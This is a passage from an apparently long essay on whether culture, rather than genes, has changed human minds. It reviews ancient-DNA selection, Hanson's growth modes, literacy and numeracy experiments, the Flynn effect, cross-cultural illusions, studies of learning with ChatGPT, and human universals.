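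The results for mental traits are harder to interpret. The team combined many variants into a score for each trait, weighting each variant by how strongly it is associated with the trait in people today. Over ten thousand years, the average score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 of a standard deviation and the score for years of schooling by 0.63, while the score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74. Most of the increase in the intelligence and schooling scores came before about 2,000 years ago. Migration within Europe does not seem to explain these increases, because the schooling result held up when the team used weights from studies of East Asians. It also held up, though more weakly, with weights from comparisons within families.

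A rise in a score is not the same as a rise in ability. Suppose the score accounts for a tenth of the differences in test results among people today. A rise of 0.74 in the score would then predict a rise of

0.74 × √0.1 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations

in test results, or about three and a half IQ points. Even that assumes that the genes did the same thing in a Neolithic village as they do in a modern school. Akbari and colleagues warn that nobody could have measured schooling or test scores in societies without writing. The variants behind the rising scores also overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism, with the change in the scores as a by-product. The team found no sign of selection on brain volume. And in Iceland over the last century, selection has pushed the schooling score down.

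Much less is known about other parts of the world. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions and found 31 strong signals of selection, many of them shared between regions. They had fewer people in each region than the Harvard team, so they were unlikely to find as many signals.

Bodies changed after farming began, and minds may have changed a little, but these changes can't be why farming began. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas took it up separately, and a mutation could have reached all of them beforehand only if it was already very old. The evidence against a genetic cause is even clearer for industrialization. Fewer than ten generations have passed since 1750, enough for selection of typical strength to raise a gene variant's frequency from 30% to about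 31%. Industrial methods also spread from Britain to Japan within about a century, far faster than any gene could have.

### Culture as a second inheritance

Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, both at the University of Maine, argue that culture is taking over from genes as the main way in which people inherit what they need. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compare the two with an equation that breeders use:

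ΔZ = h²S / G.

ΔZ is how far a trait changes per unit of time. The heritability h² measures how much of the trait's variation is inherited, S measures how selective the process is, and G is the length of a generation. A genetic generation takes at least a decade or two, but a cultural generation, the time between learning something and passing it on, can take seconds. Learners can also choose whom to copy, which raises S, and teachers correct mistakes, which raises h².

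When culture solves a problem first, there is less selection for a genetic solution. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, so selection against difficult births has weakened, and a daughter born this way is more likely to need the operation herself. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution?* (2025) gives glasses as another example. Waring and Wood expect such cases to multiply until people depend on their group's culture for almost everything and societies begin to resemble single organisms. They think we have only recently entered the last of three stages, and concede that genes still play "an overwhelmingly large role" in human traits.

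The comparison with organisms has drawn the most criticism. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) notes that when single cells first formed animals, the animal began to reproduce as a unit and most of its cells stopped reproducing independently. Societies do not have offspring in this way, and their members go on having children. He builds on objections by Daniel McShea, who noted that human groups overlap and that a person can change occupation, whereas specialised cells mostly cannot change function.

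*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) also challenges the claim about inheritance. Genes pass from parent to child, while ideas go back and forth. For example, one person suggests a theory, a second drafts a paper about it, the first sees a mistake in the draft, and the second changes her next talk. Nobody can say who is the parent and who is the offspring, so terms such as heritability have no clear meaning. That seems right for two colleagues, but it's less convincing for a small child learning a language, where nearly everything passes in one direction.

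Waring and Wood's proposed measure of the takeover also has a flaw. Their index is culture's share of the differences between people that culture and genes together explain, so it can fall when culture's effect is most complete. If a country vaccinates everyone against measles, for example, vaccination explains none of the remaining differences in who falls ill, even though it is the reason hardly anyone does.

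Even if people now adapt faster through culture than through genes, fast adaptation need not make them strange. Glasses or a successful caesarean can let someone live a more ordinary life than they otherwise could.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economic growth gives another way to compare the transformations. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, Hanson (1998) treated the world economy since two million BC as a series of periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth. To join an old mode to a new one, he used a formula from economics:

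C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

Here x and y are the sizes of the old and new economies, each growing at its own constant rate, and a sets how they combine. When a is 1 they simply add up. A higher a gives a sharper switch, because the new economy replaces the old one. A lower a gives a more gradual switch, because each helps the other to produce. Applying the formula twice joins three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part of the economy |
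|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each new mode of economic growth was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. In Hanson's model, the parameter a is higher when the old and new modes compete and lower when they complement each other. It is 2.4 for the change to farming, which makes sense because farmers and foragers competed for the same land, but only 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson took this to mean that factories and farms complemented each other, and that the change was still under way when he wrote, which is why the economy was doubling about every 15 years rather than every six.

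At a doubling time of 15 years, the economy grows about 15,000 times as fast as it did under foraging, yet human bodies are still much the same. The shifts to farming and industry therefore show that technology and production can speed up enormously without a new kind of brain.

Growth rates do not show that people before and after such a change cannot understand each other. In a magazine article quoted on his blog, Hanson wrote that our economy "would stupefy a Roman merchant" as much as Rome's would have confounded a caveman. But a patient teacher could explain it to the merchant, as to the farmer at the stock exchange. Growth rates also do not show that minds stayed the same, since farming and schooling may have changed how people think without changing their genes.

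The figure for foraging is also much less reliable than it looks. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million some 1.25 million years later. That is a fiftyfold increase, or 5.6 doublings, which gives one doubling about every 220,000 years, almost the same as the figure in the table. Two points cannot show whether growth was steady in between, or whether it sped up when our species appeared or when people first made art. Klein's revolution could therefore have happened without showing up in these data.

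Others see one continuous acceleration where Hanson sees separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output has taken to double since the year 0. The first five doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, with no obvious break between farming and industry. Hanson had tested a curve of this kind, but its average error was 10%, against less than 2% for his modes, and it reached infinity in 2004. The last doublings on the list took 15 years, 20 years and then more than 20, so growth has slowed since the 1970s. The slowdown is also a problem for Hanson's model, in which the doubling time falls towards six years. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one contributor doubted that elaborate mathematics adds much to ordinary argument when the data are this bad.

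### The limits of the record

Hanson used his modes to forecast the next one. If it speeds up growth as much as one of the earlier changes did, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but he based it on three ratios, one of which compares the growth of the foraging economy with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. In the abstract of a later version, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

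Three transitions are also very few cases for judging whether biology has to change. Farming and industry both began without a new kind of brain, but they are not independent cases, because industry began among people who already farmed. The step from apes to human foragers did involve new brains, and Vinge relied on it when he compared superhuman minds with ours. His supporters can argue that the only difference in kind in the record came with a change in minds. But tools and bodies changed each other gradually, over more than three million years, so even this example does not show that a new mind came first and led to a new way of life.

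It is harder to settle whether early people thought as we do, because we have to infer their thoughts from what they left behind. In *Symbolism Without Symbols?*, Soressi (2026) argues that archaeologists should not infer symbols from objects just because they seem to have no practical use. A symbol means something only because a group agrees that it does, and that agreement disappeared with the group. If archaeologists applied their criteria consistently, many animals would count as symbol users too. Ochre shows how easily such inferences can go wrong. People at Blombos engraved some pieces, but *Unveiling the multifunctional use of ochre in the Middle Stone Age* (2025) reports that they used others as specialised tools for working the edges of stone points.

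The absence of such objects proves even less. The Sulawesi stencil was in a cave full of well-studied paintings, yet researchers had overlooked it for years, according to Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia*. Songs, stories and rules about whom to marry leave nothing to dig up. People can also give up a technology without any change in their minds. The Aboriginal people of Tasmania stopped making bone tools, one of the items on Klein's list, thousands of years before Europeans arrived, and nobody supposes that their brains had changed.

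## Experiments on how culture changes thinking

To find out how far culture alone can change thinking, psychologists compare adults who differ in schooling, language or surroundings, or test the same adults before and after they learn something.

### Learning to read

Practised readers have a brain area for reading, but natural selection can hardly have produced it, because writing is only about five thousand years old and until recently few people could read. In 2010 the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues published brain scans of 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The participants looked at sentences, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech, while a functional MRI scanner tracked blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity.

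A small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, the visual word form area, responded strongly to writing in people who could read. According to the review *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, written sentences also activated readers' whole left-hemisphere language circuit, and one of their speech areas responded more strongly to the sounds of language than it did in people who could not read. Most of these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. The visual word form area responded less to faces in readers, and the team speculated that literacy might make people slightly worse at perceiving faces.

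Ten illiterate people is a small group, and adults who never learned to read usually also differ from readers in income and health. Scanning the same people repeatedly avoids this problem. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school (*The emergence of the visual word form*, 2018). Within months, the word area appeared at a spot that had responded weakly to tools, and the spot kept that response. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues found that adults' brains change too. After six months of reading lessons, villagers in northern India had stronger links between the visual cortex and structures deep in the brain (*Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, 2017). Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues scanned a larger group of Indian adults in 2019 and found no loss of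 response to faces.

Learning to read makes it harder to treat mirror images as the same. Treating them as the same is useful for recognizing a dog whether it faces left or right, but a reader has to tell b from d. In 2014 Felipe Pegado and colleagues asked people to judge quickly whether two pictures or strings of letters were the same, counting mirror images as the same. Mirrored pairs slowed readers down, even when the pairs were pictures, but did not slow illiterate adults. People who had learned to read as adults were also slower on mirrored pairs.

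Writing, a cultural invention, changes how people see things that have nothing to do with writing. The physical changes behind this seem to be the ordinary kind that all learning causes. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a post-mortem count of neurons in part of men's hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Men with at least eight years of schooling had no more neurons there than men with four years or fewer.

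### Reasoning from words alone

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to Central Asia to look for changes in reasoning as the government opened schools and forced peasants into collective farms. His team asked people to solve syllogisms. In one, the team told them that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Many peasants who could not read declined to answer. One said that he had only ever seen a black bear and did not talk about things he had not seen. These peasants did better on familiar subjects, and people with a year or two of schooling solved nearly all the problems. Luria concluded that reasoning from words alone develops when social life changes.

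His comparison can't show which change mattered, because the people who had been to school could also read and had worked on collective farms. In those years, the peasants also had good reason not to make claims to strangers from the city about things they had not seen. Their refusals were logical too, since "I speak only of what I have seen, I have not seen those bears, so I cannot speak of them" is a valid argument.

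Later work suggests that the peasants had a different idea of what the question was for. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris gave similar problems to Brazilian adults with little or no schooling. The adults reasoned from unfamiliar premises much more accurately when the problems were set on a distant planet. If a change of setting is enough to improve their reasoning, people who fail Luria's test probably have the ability already but lack the habit of using it on a stranger's puzzles.

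Because some of the Vai people of Liberia learned to read outside school, psychologists could study the effects of reading separately from those of schooling. The Vai have their own script, which one of them invented in the nineteenth century. Men learned it from friends or relatives and used it for letters and accounts. Other Vai learned to read Arabic in Qur'anic schools, and some learned English in government schools. In the 1970s the American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested several hundred adults and published the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). People who could read only Vai did scarcely better on syllogisms and sorting tasks than people who could not read at all, which suggests that reading by itself does little to make reasoning more abstract.

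English schooling helped with syllogisms, mostly by making people better at explaining their answers. The Vai readers were better at tasks that resembled how they used their script. They gave clearer instructions for a board game to someone who had never seen it, much as a letter writer must for a distant reader. Qur'anic students, who memorised scripture in order, were better at recalling a list that grew by one item at a time.

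Scribner and Cole's study also has limits. Nobody assigned Vai children to schools at random, so abler or richer children may have been more likely to go. And few books existed in the Vai script, so Scribner and Cole could not test how several centuries of libraries might change a society's thinking. But their study is good evidence against the idea that literacy alone turns one kind of mind into another, because each practice mainly improved the skills it exercised.

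### Numbers without number words

The Pirahã, a few hundred hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, speak a language without words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues tested 14 Pirahã adults. When the researchers took objects away from a group of ten, one at a time, some people began using the word that linguists had translated as "one" when six were left. They also showed people spools of thread and asked them to put down the same number of balloons. People almost always succeeded when the spools stayed visible in a row, but their answers became approximate when the researchers hid the spools before people answered or dropped them one by one into a can.

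The errors grew in proportion to the number, with a typical spread of about 15% of it. If answers follow a bell curve around the true number n with that spread, the chance that the nearest whole number is right is

P = 2Φ(0.5 ÷ 0.15n) − 1,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For four objects this is about 60%, and for ten about 26%. Animals and babies estimate quantities in the same rough way, as do other adults when they have no time to count.

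Pierre Pica and colleagues found much the same in 2004 among 55 speakers of Munduruku, another Amazonian language. It has number words up to about five, and its speakers use most of them loosely. The Munduruku compared clouds of up to 80 dots almost as well as ten French adults did. But when they saw, for example, six dots go into a can and four come out, they often could not tell how many remained, although the answer was always small enough for them to name.

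Researchers disagree about how far the difficulty extends. Peter Gordon, who published the first Pirahã experiments in 2004, had found errors even when the objects were in plain view. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found such errors again in 2012 and pointed out that Madora had earlier taught number words in the village where Frank's team worked. All these studies tested very few people, so the lessons in one village could have had a large effect on the results.

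Frank and another group of colleagues then tried the tasks on English speakers in Boston while having them repeat spoken words, which stopped them from counting silently. They also began to give approximate answers. This suggests that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact quantities, and that people in any culture estimate when they can't use it. Clark and Chalmers might count such a reliable tool as part of the mind, but the Bostonians and the Pirahã seem to have the same underlying mental abilities.

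### Rising and falling test scores

The largest measured change in thinking is the rise in intelligence test scores during the twentieth century, called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, two large meta-analyses found a gain of about three IQ points per decade. If the genetic changes that Akbari and colleagues found in ancient DNA raised scores at all, they raised them by perhaps three and a half points in ten thousand years, a gain that the Flynn effect produced about every twelve years.

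A gain of three IQ points per decade adds up to 30 points over a century. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an average person from 1920 would score about 70 by the standards of 2020. That is two standard deviations below the average, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Letters from 1920 give good reason to doubt that half the population was disabled, so either the tests measure something much narrower than intelligence, or they measure different things at different times.

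Flynn's own explanation drew on Luria's interviews. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child today says that both are mammals. Flynn thought an American of 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The older answer reflects more practical concerns, but the newer one earns credit on a test. In Flynn's account, people had put on "scientific spectacles", meaning that they had become used to sorting the world into abstract classes and reasoning about things they had never encountered. Consistent with this, *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reported that gains were about twice as large on tests of fluid intelligence, which pose unfamiliar puzzles, as on tests of learned knowledge such as vocabulary.

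Scores have since fallen in several countries, and some researchers blamed genes, arguing that less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains how he and Ole Rogeberg tested this. Norway examined nearly all its young men for military service, and average scores rose for those born from 1962 to 1975, then fell for those born up to 1991. If genes were the cause, scores would fall across the population but not from older to younger brothers, since being born in a later year does not give a brother worse genes.

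Bratsberg and Rogeberg therefore compared full brothers. Adjusting only for birth order, they first found that scores rose and then fell within families, but the fall was smaller than in the population. They then allowed for three complications. The brothers of a very high scorer tend to score nearer the average. The disadvantage of being born later can itself change over time. And towards the end, more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was larger than the raw figures suggested. With these corrections, the trend within families fully matched the trend across them. Their original paper, *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), controls for everything brothers share and finds no evidence for a genetic cause of the decline, according to its abstract. Bratsberg adds that less able men in the data had fewer children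 than other men. The study doesn't identify which change in the environment was responsible.

Whether intelligence itself rose or fell is harder to answer. Psychologists describe a person's result on one part of a test as

x = τ + λ·g + e,

where g is general ability, measured from the average, λ is how strongly this part of the test depends on g, τ is the score of someone with average ability, and e is everything else. A comparison of generations is fair only if τ and λ have stayed the same. If a vocabulary test includes words that have dropped out of use, τ falls, and young people get lower scores without being any less able.

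In 2004, *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* reported that this condition failed in data from several countries, so the gains could not simply be gains in intelligence. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Norway in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*. They found that the rise up to 1993 came mostly from puzzles with patterns of figures, while the later decline came mostly from vocabulary and arithmetic. In their view, neither trend reflects a change in general ability.

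But the Norwegian test has changed somewhat since 1954, although they describe it as unchanged. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, report that the armed forces modernised the arithmetic section in the mid-1960s and made it multiple choice in the 1990s, around the time scores began to fall. They also point out that problems with a test do not rule out a real decline in ability. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found such a decline on a puzzle test that measured the same thing throughout, though the test covered only one kind of reasoning.

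The cultural view can be right even if general intelligence hasn't changed. If millions of people became much better at abstract puzzles and, later, worse at mental arithmetic, culture changed cognition on a large scale within a few generations. But about 2% of people in 1920 already scored at or above the 2020 average, so this wasn't the change in kind that the altered-mind view requires.

### What people see

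Perception ought to be harder for culture to change than test-taking. The best-known evidence that culture affects perception comes from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have fins at their ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it.

Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits published the classic study in 1966. They showed 12 versions of the Müller-Lyer figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world and asked which line was longer. People in Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion. San foragers in the Kalahari and African workers at a gold mine near Johannesburg saw almost none. The researchers suggested that growing up among rectangular buildings teaches people to see the fins as the corners of rooms and boxes, which makes one line look farther away and therefore longer. Later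 writers took this to mean that most humans who ever lived would not have seen the illusion at all.

Amir and Firestone (2025) argue in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* that culture almost certainly does not create the Müller-Lyer illusion. Guppies from a tank of gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food, and then chose the line that looks longer to us. People who have been blind from birth experience a version of the illusion when they trace raised lines with a finger. Nine children in northern India who were born with dense cataracts all saw the illusion soon after surgery gave them clear sight for the first time. Even if each child had made only one choice, the odds of this happening by chance would be 1 in 512.

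Amir and Firestone also found problems in the original data. Segall's team threw out participants whose answers looked confused or biased, which removed more than half of some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu scored closer to Westerners. One tester admitted an urge to correct people who gave an answer he did not expect. Most of the groups with a weak illusion lived in rectangular houses, and a 1905 study had found the strongest illusion among forest peoples in southern India.

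These arguments work well against the claim that Western culture creates the illusion, but they are less decisive about whether culture makes it stronger or weaker. The guppies and the nine children chose between two lines, which shows that they had the illusion but not how strong it was. The flaws in Segall's study are reasons to repeat it, but they aren't evidence that all the groups were really alike.

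Ivan Kroupin and colleagues have since found large differences with other pictures. One is the Coffer illusion, a pattern like a panelled door in which a viewer can see either rectangles or circles. Their paper *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. According to blue News (2025), 81% of the Western group saw only rectangles and 48% of the villagers saw only circles, so about half the villagers saw circles first and then rectangles, and about a sixth of the Westerners did the reverse. Kroupin's team ran a larger set of experiments for *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* and found that villagers often missed shapes that were obvious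 to Western viewers, and vice versa.

Himba villagers and Londoners differ in much besides architecture, including how many printed pictures they have seen, how used they are to psychologists' questions and, somewhat, their genes. In 2012, Serge Caparos and colleagues avoided the genetic difference by testing Himba who had moved to a town. On the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles, the townspeople were closer to Westerners than the villagers were. Surroundings evidently matter, but it is unclear which part of them is responsible. Reading seems not to be, since *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* (Dolan, 2021) reports that illiterate people see illusions of shape and colour just as readers do.

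Seeing circles first is very different from having a bat's sonar, Nagel's example of an experience humans cannot fully imagine. Both groups have human eyes, and the people who found both shapes knew what each group was seeing.

### Writing with ChatGPT

The newest cultural change that researchers have tested is the use of chatbots. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Over three sessions, the researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Connections between brain regions were strongest in people who used no tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt less ownership of their essays. According to *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026),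 in the early sessions 83% of the ChatGPT group could not recall a sentence from the essay they had just produced.

In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote unaided showed weaker connections in some frequency bands, which the team took as a sign that they were not fully engaged. The team called the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

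Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comment on* that the study needed about 159 participants, nearly three times as many as it had. The study's team ran up to a thousand statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how it guarded against chance results. It counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few such connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. The account of the fourth session is also inconsistent about which group quoted its essays more accurately. People who had used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who had used nothing, which weakens the case that relying on tools in general builds up a debt.

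The result about quoting also has a simpler explanation. People remember their own sentences better than those a machine wrote for them, and forgetting the machine's sentences is not a sign of damaged memory. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) treats the study as a limited signal about memory and ownership, and does not use its EEG results as evidence about competence.

Larger experiments have tested how people perform after a chatbot is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, all participants worked on twelve fraction problems, and some were given a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while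 the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and the chatbot could help weak participants reach three. In the second trial, they excluded people based on a test taken before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank, with the chatbot group solving 71% and the group without it 77%. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. The harm was concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had a chatbot. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated.

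Each trial took about a quarter of an hour, so the results don't show what years of use would do. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Together with the trials, this is decent evidence that people learn less when a machine does the work. That could matter enormously for a society, but a person who hasn't practised fractions still has a mind capable of learning them.

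### Whether culture builds the mechanisms too

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children acquire special mechanisms for learning from others, such as imitation and the ability to work out what someone else believes, from the people around them, much as they acquire reading. Most accounts of cumulative culture assume that these mechanisms are genetic. In Heyes's account, genes provide simpler traits that lead babies to tolerate company and pay attention to faces and voices, along with unusually powerful general abilities to learn and remember.

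Imitation is Heyes's best case. A baby cannot see its own face, so it is unclear how it could know which movement matches a smile. Some psychologists concluded from experiments in the 1970s that newborns can imitate faces, which would mean the matching is innate. Heyes thinks babies learn it, because adults constantly copy a baby's expressions back to it. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies four times in their first nine weeks and found no imitation. The babies stuck out their tongues just as often when the adult did something else as when the adult stuck out theirs.

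Heyes also cites evidence that people learn to understand beliefs. In the late 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a sign language after new schools brought them together. Its first users had few signs for thinking and believing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that, as adults, these users did poorly at predicting where someone would look for an object that had been moved while that person was away. When tested again two years after the first test, they had learned more signs for thinking and believing, and they did better.

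Nativists, who hold that evolution built specialised mechanisms of this kind into the mind, draw the opposite lesson from Nicaragua. Steven Pinker has pointed out that the children created a grammar much richer than anything adults had shown them. That is hard to explain if culture had to supply the mechanism for language. Nativists also cite experiments from 2005 in which 15-month-old babies looked longer when a person seemed to act on knowledge she could not have had. Other laboratories have often failed to repeat results like these.

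Heyes's argument from twin research is also weaker than it looks. A study of 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins found that differences in how well they understood beliefs came mostly from their environments, not their genes. This helps explain why some children understand beliefs better than others, but it doesn't show that the ability they share is learned. Similarly, most differences in how many fingers adults have come from accidents, even though people don't learn to have fingers.

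Heyes is probably at least partly right about imitation, but the case for language is much less convincing. If she is right about even one mechanism, the line between cultural change and a change in the mind is less sharp than the altered-mind view requires. People with our genes but a very different upbringing could lack something as basic as a quick grasp of what others believe, or have some mechanism that we lack.

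They would be beyond explanation, though, only if an adult from our time could not acquire the mechanism. The Nicaraguan signers acquired theirs in their twenties, and illiterate adults can learn to read. Counting is the most difficult case. The linguist Daniel Everett wrote in 2005 that Pirahã adults had asked him for lessons, and that after eight months of evening classes none could count to ten. He attributed this to a lack of interest in foreign knowledge, not a lack of ability. Madora's lessons in another village may have been more successful.

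A first language is the only thing people seem to have to learn early. In 2002 Rachel Mayberry and colleagues compared deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language between the ages of about nine and fifteen. Those who had lost their hearing after learning to speak used ASL nearly as well as people who had signed from birth. Those who had grown up with almost no language before then still struggled with its grammar decades later. So people can miss something in childhood that later teaching can't fully supply. But a visitor from our time would already have a first language. To differ from the visitor in this way, our descendants would need some other ability that is as basic and as hard to acquire late. No experiment has found such a difference between any two living cultures.

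## What cultures share and what happened when strangers met

Experiments compare a few groups at a time, but anthropologists have records of hundreds of societies. Defenders of the altered-mind view can use these records to argue that people from very different cultures understand one another because they share a biology. Grace and Mowshowitz relied on a similar argument when they answered Hanson. If the argument is right, we should still be able to understand descendants who share our biology, however odd their customs become.

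### The Universal People

In 1991, the American anthropologist Donald Brown published the best-known list of what all cultures share. He recalls in Literary Universals' *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)* (2017) that he had given up the idea of a book until he thought of presenting the list as a description of an imaginary tribe, the "Universal People". *Human Universals* (Brown, 2002) gives the list in alphabetical order, beginning with abstraction in speech and thought. Other early entries include baby talk, false beliefs and beliefs about death.

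Only some of the universals on such a list are evidence of a shared mind. *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) gives three kinds of cause. Some customs, such as cooking, were so useful that the earliest people took them wherever they went. Others reflect physical facts. For example, every language has words for relatives because everyone has parents, and many unrelated languages call the pupil of the eye a little person because people see their own small reflection in it. The remaining universals, such as emotions and elementary logical ideas like "not" and "or", come from the way human minds work.

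A universal can also be too general to help a visitor much. Someone who knows that every people has beliefs about death knows to ask about them, but not what a particular people believes. Asking about death is roughly where Winch thought an outsider should start.

The evidence for the list is also uneven. Brown admits that nobody can examine every society and that most of the sampling has not been rigorous. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse point out that Brown's 1991 book provides no data and that its claims are hypotheses still in need of evidence.

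### Why evolution keeps minds alike

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave a reason to expect a common human mind even without a complete survey. Complex organs need many genes that work together, but sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes at random. If the genes for an eye differed greatly from person to person, children would inherit parts that did not fit together, like an engine built from a mixture of Honda and Toyota parts.

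Suppose that a mechanism needs n genes, and that a fraction p of people have each gene, independently of the others. The share of people who have the whole set is then

P = pⁿ.

In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a mechanism that needs six genes, each present in a tenth of the population. Only one person in a million would have all six. Natural selection would hardly favour any of the genes, because a person who had one would almost always lack some of the others. Even if 99% of people had each gene, a mechanism that needed a hundred genes would work in only about 37% of people. Complex mechanisms can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone comes to have the genes for them.

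Tooby and Cosmides expect this to be as true of mechanisms in the mind as of eyes and stomachs. People differ genetically, but mostly in ways that don't change the overall design. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. The residents would hardly notice the difference, but termites that ate the wooden house could not eat the stone one. They suggest that much human genetic variation protects against parasites in this way. They also cite a finding that about 85% of the variation lies within local groups, 8% between groups of the same race and 7% between races.

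Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein's brain must have had nearly the same design as a village idiot's, and that old and new kinds of human could not coexist in one interbreeding species. He thought people take this similarity between human brains so much for granted that they wrongly expect an artificial mind to have emotions like theirs.

The argument has exceptions. A single genetic switch can produce two very different bodies from almost the same genes, as with males and females. Some wasps even have two kinds of male. The argument allows differences of degree, too. Everyone may have a mechanism for anger, but some people lose their temper far more easily than others, and a society of such people might be hard to live in. The small genetic shifts that Akbari and colleagues found in ancient DNA also fit the argument. If Heyes is right that children learn some of their mental mechanisms from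 other people, those mechanisms need not be universal.

For the altered-mind view, the most important limit is that the argument assumes ordinary reproduction. A carmaker can redesign many parts of an engine at once so that they still fit together, and genetic engineers might one day do the same with a brain. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) write in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that biology is not fixed and that, with the right interventions, "anyone or anything could be successively modified into a watermelon or an elephant". The argument therefore gives a reason to expect our descendants to think much as we do only if they are unaltered.

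In the same work, Tooby and Cosmides argue that babies could not learn a language without sharing certain expectations with adults. A baby who hears the word "cup" has to guess whether it means the cup, its handle or the tea inside. Babies tend to assume that it means the whole object, which is what adults tend to mean. Tooby and Cosmides call the whole set of such shared expectations "metaculture", and argue that an anthropologist among strangers depends on it too. The less two people share, the harder it is for them to communicate, and if they shared nothing, they couldn't communicate at all.

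Davidson reached a similar conclusion about translation without mentioning biology. He thought translation required agreement, and Tooby and Cosmides add a cause for that agreement. On their account, cultural variety is not evidence against a common mind, and Nettle and Heintz argue that producing that variety requires an evolved psychology. But anthropologists' success doesn't show how much of the common ground is genetic. People everywhere also live in a world of solid objects, hot sun and hungry children, and some of their agreement may come from that.

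### Songs

Music is a good test of what cultures share because it varies so much. In *Universality and diversity in human song*, Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019) searched an archive of writings on 315 societies and found music in 309 of them, and other documents described music in the remaining six. They also studied 4,709 descriptions of singing from 60 societies chosen to represent the world's cultures. The occasions differed most in how formal, lively and religious they were. On these measures, the variation within a typical society was about six times the variation between societies. But the three measures captured only about 27% of the differences in the descriptions, so cultures may differ more in the rest.

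Mehr and colleagues also collected 118 recordings from 86 societies. They asked 29,357 visitors to a website whether each song was for dancing, soothing a baby, healing the sick or expressing love. The visitors answered correctly 42.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They did best with dance songs (54.4%) and barely beat chance with love songs (26.2%).

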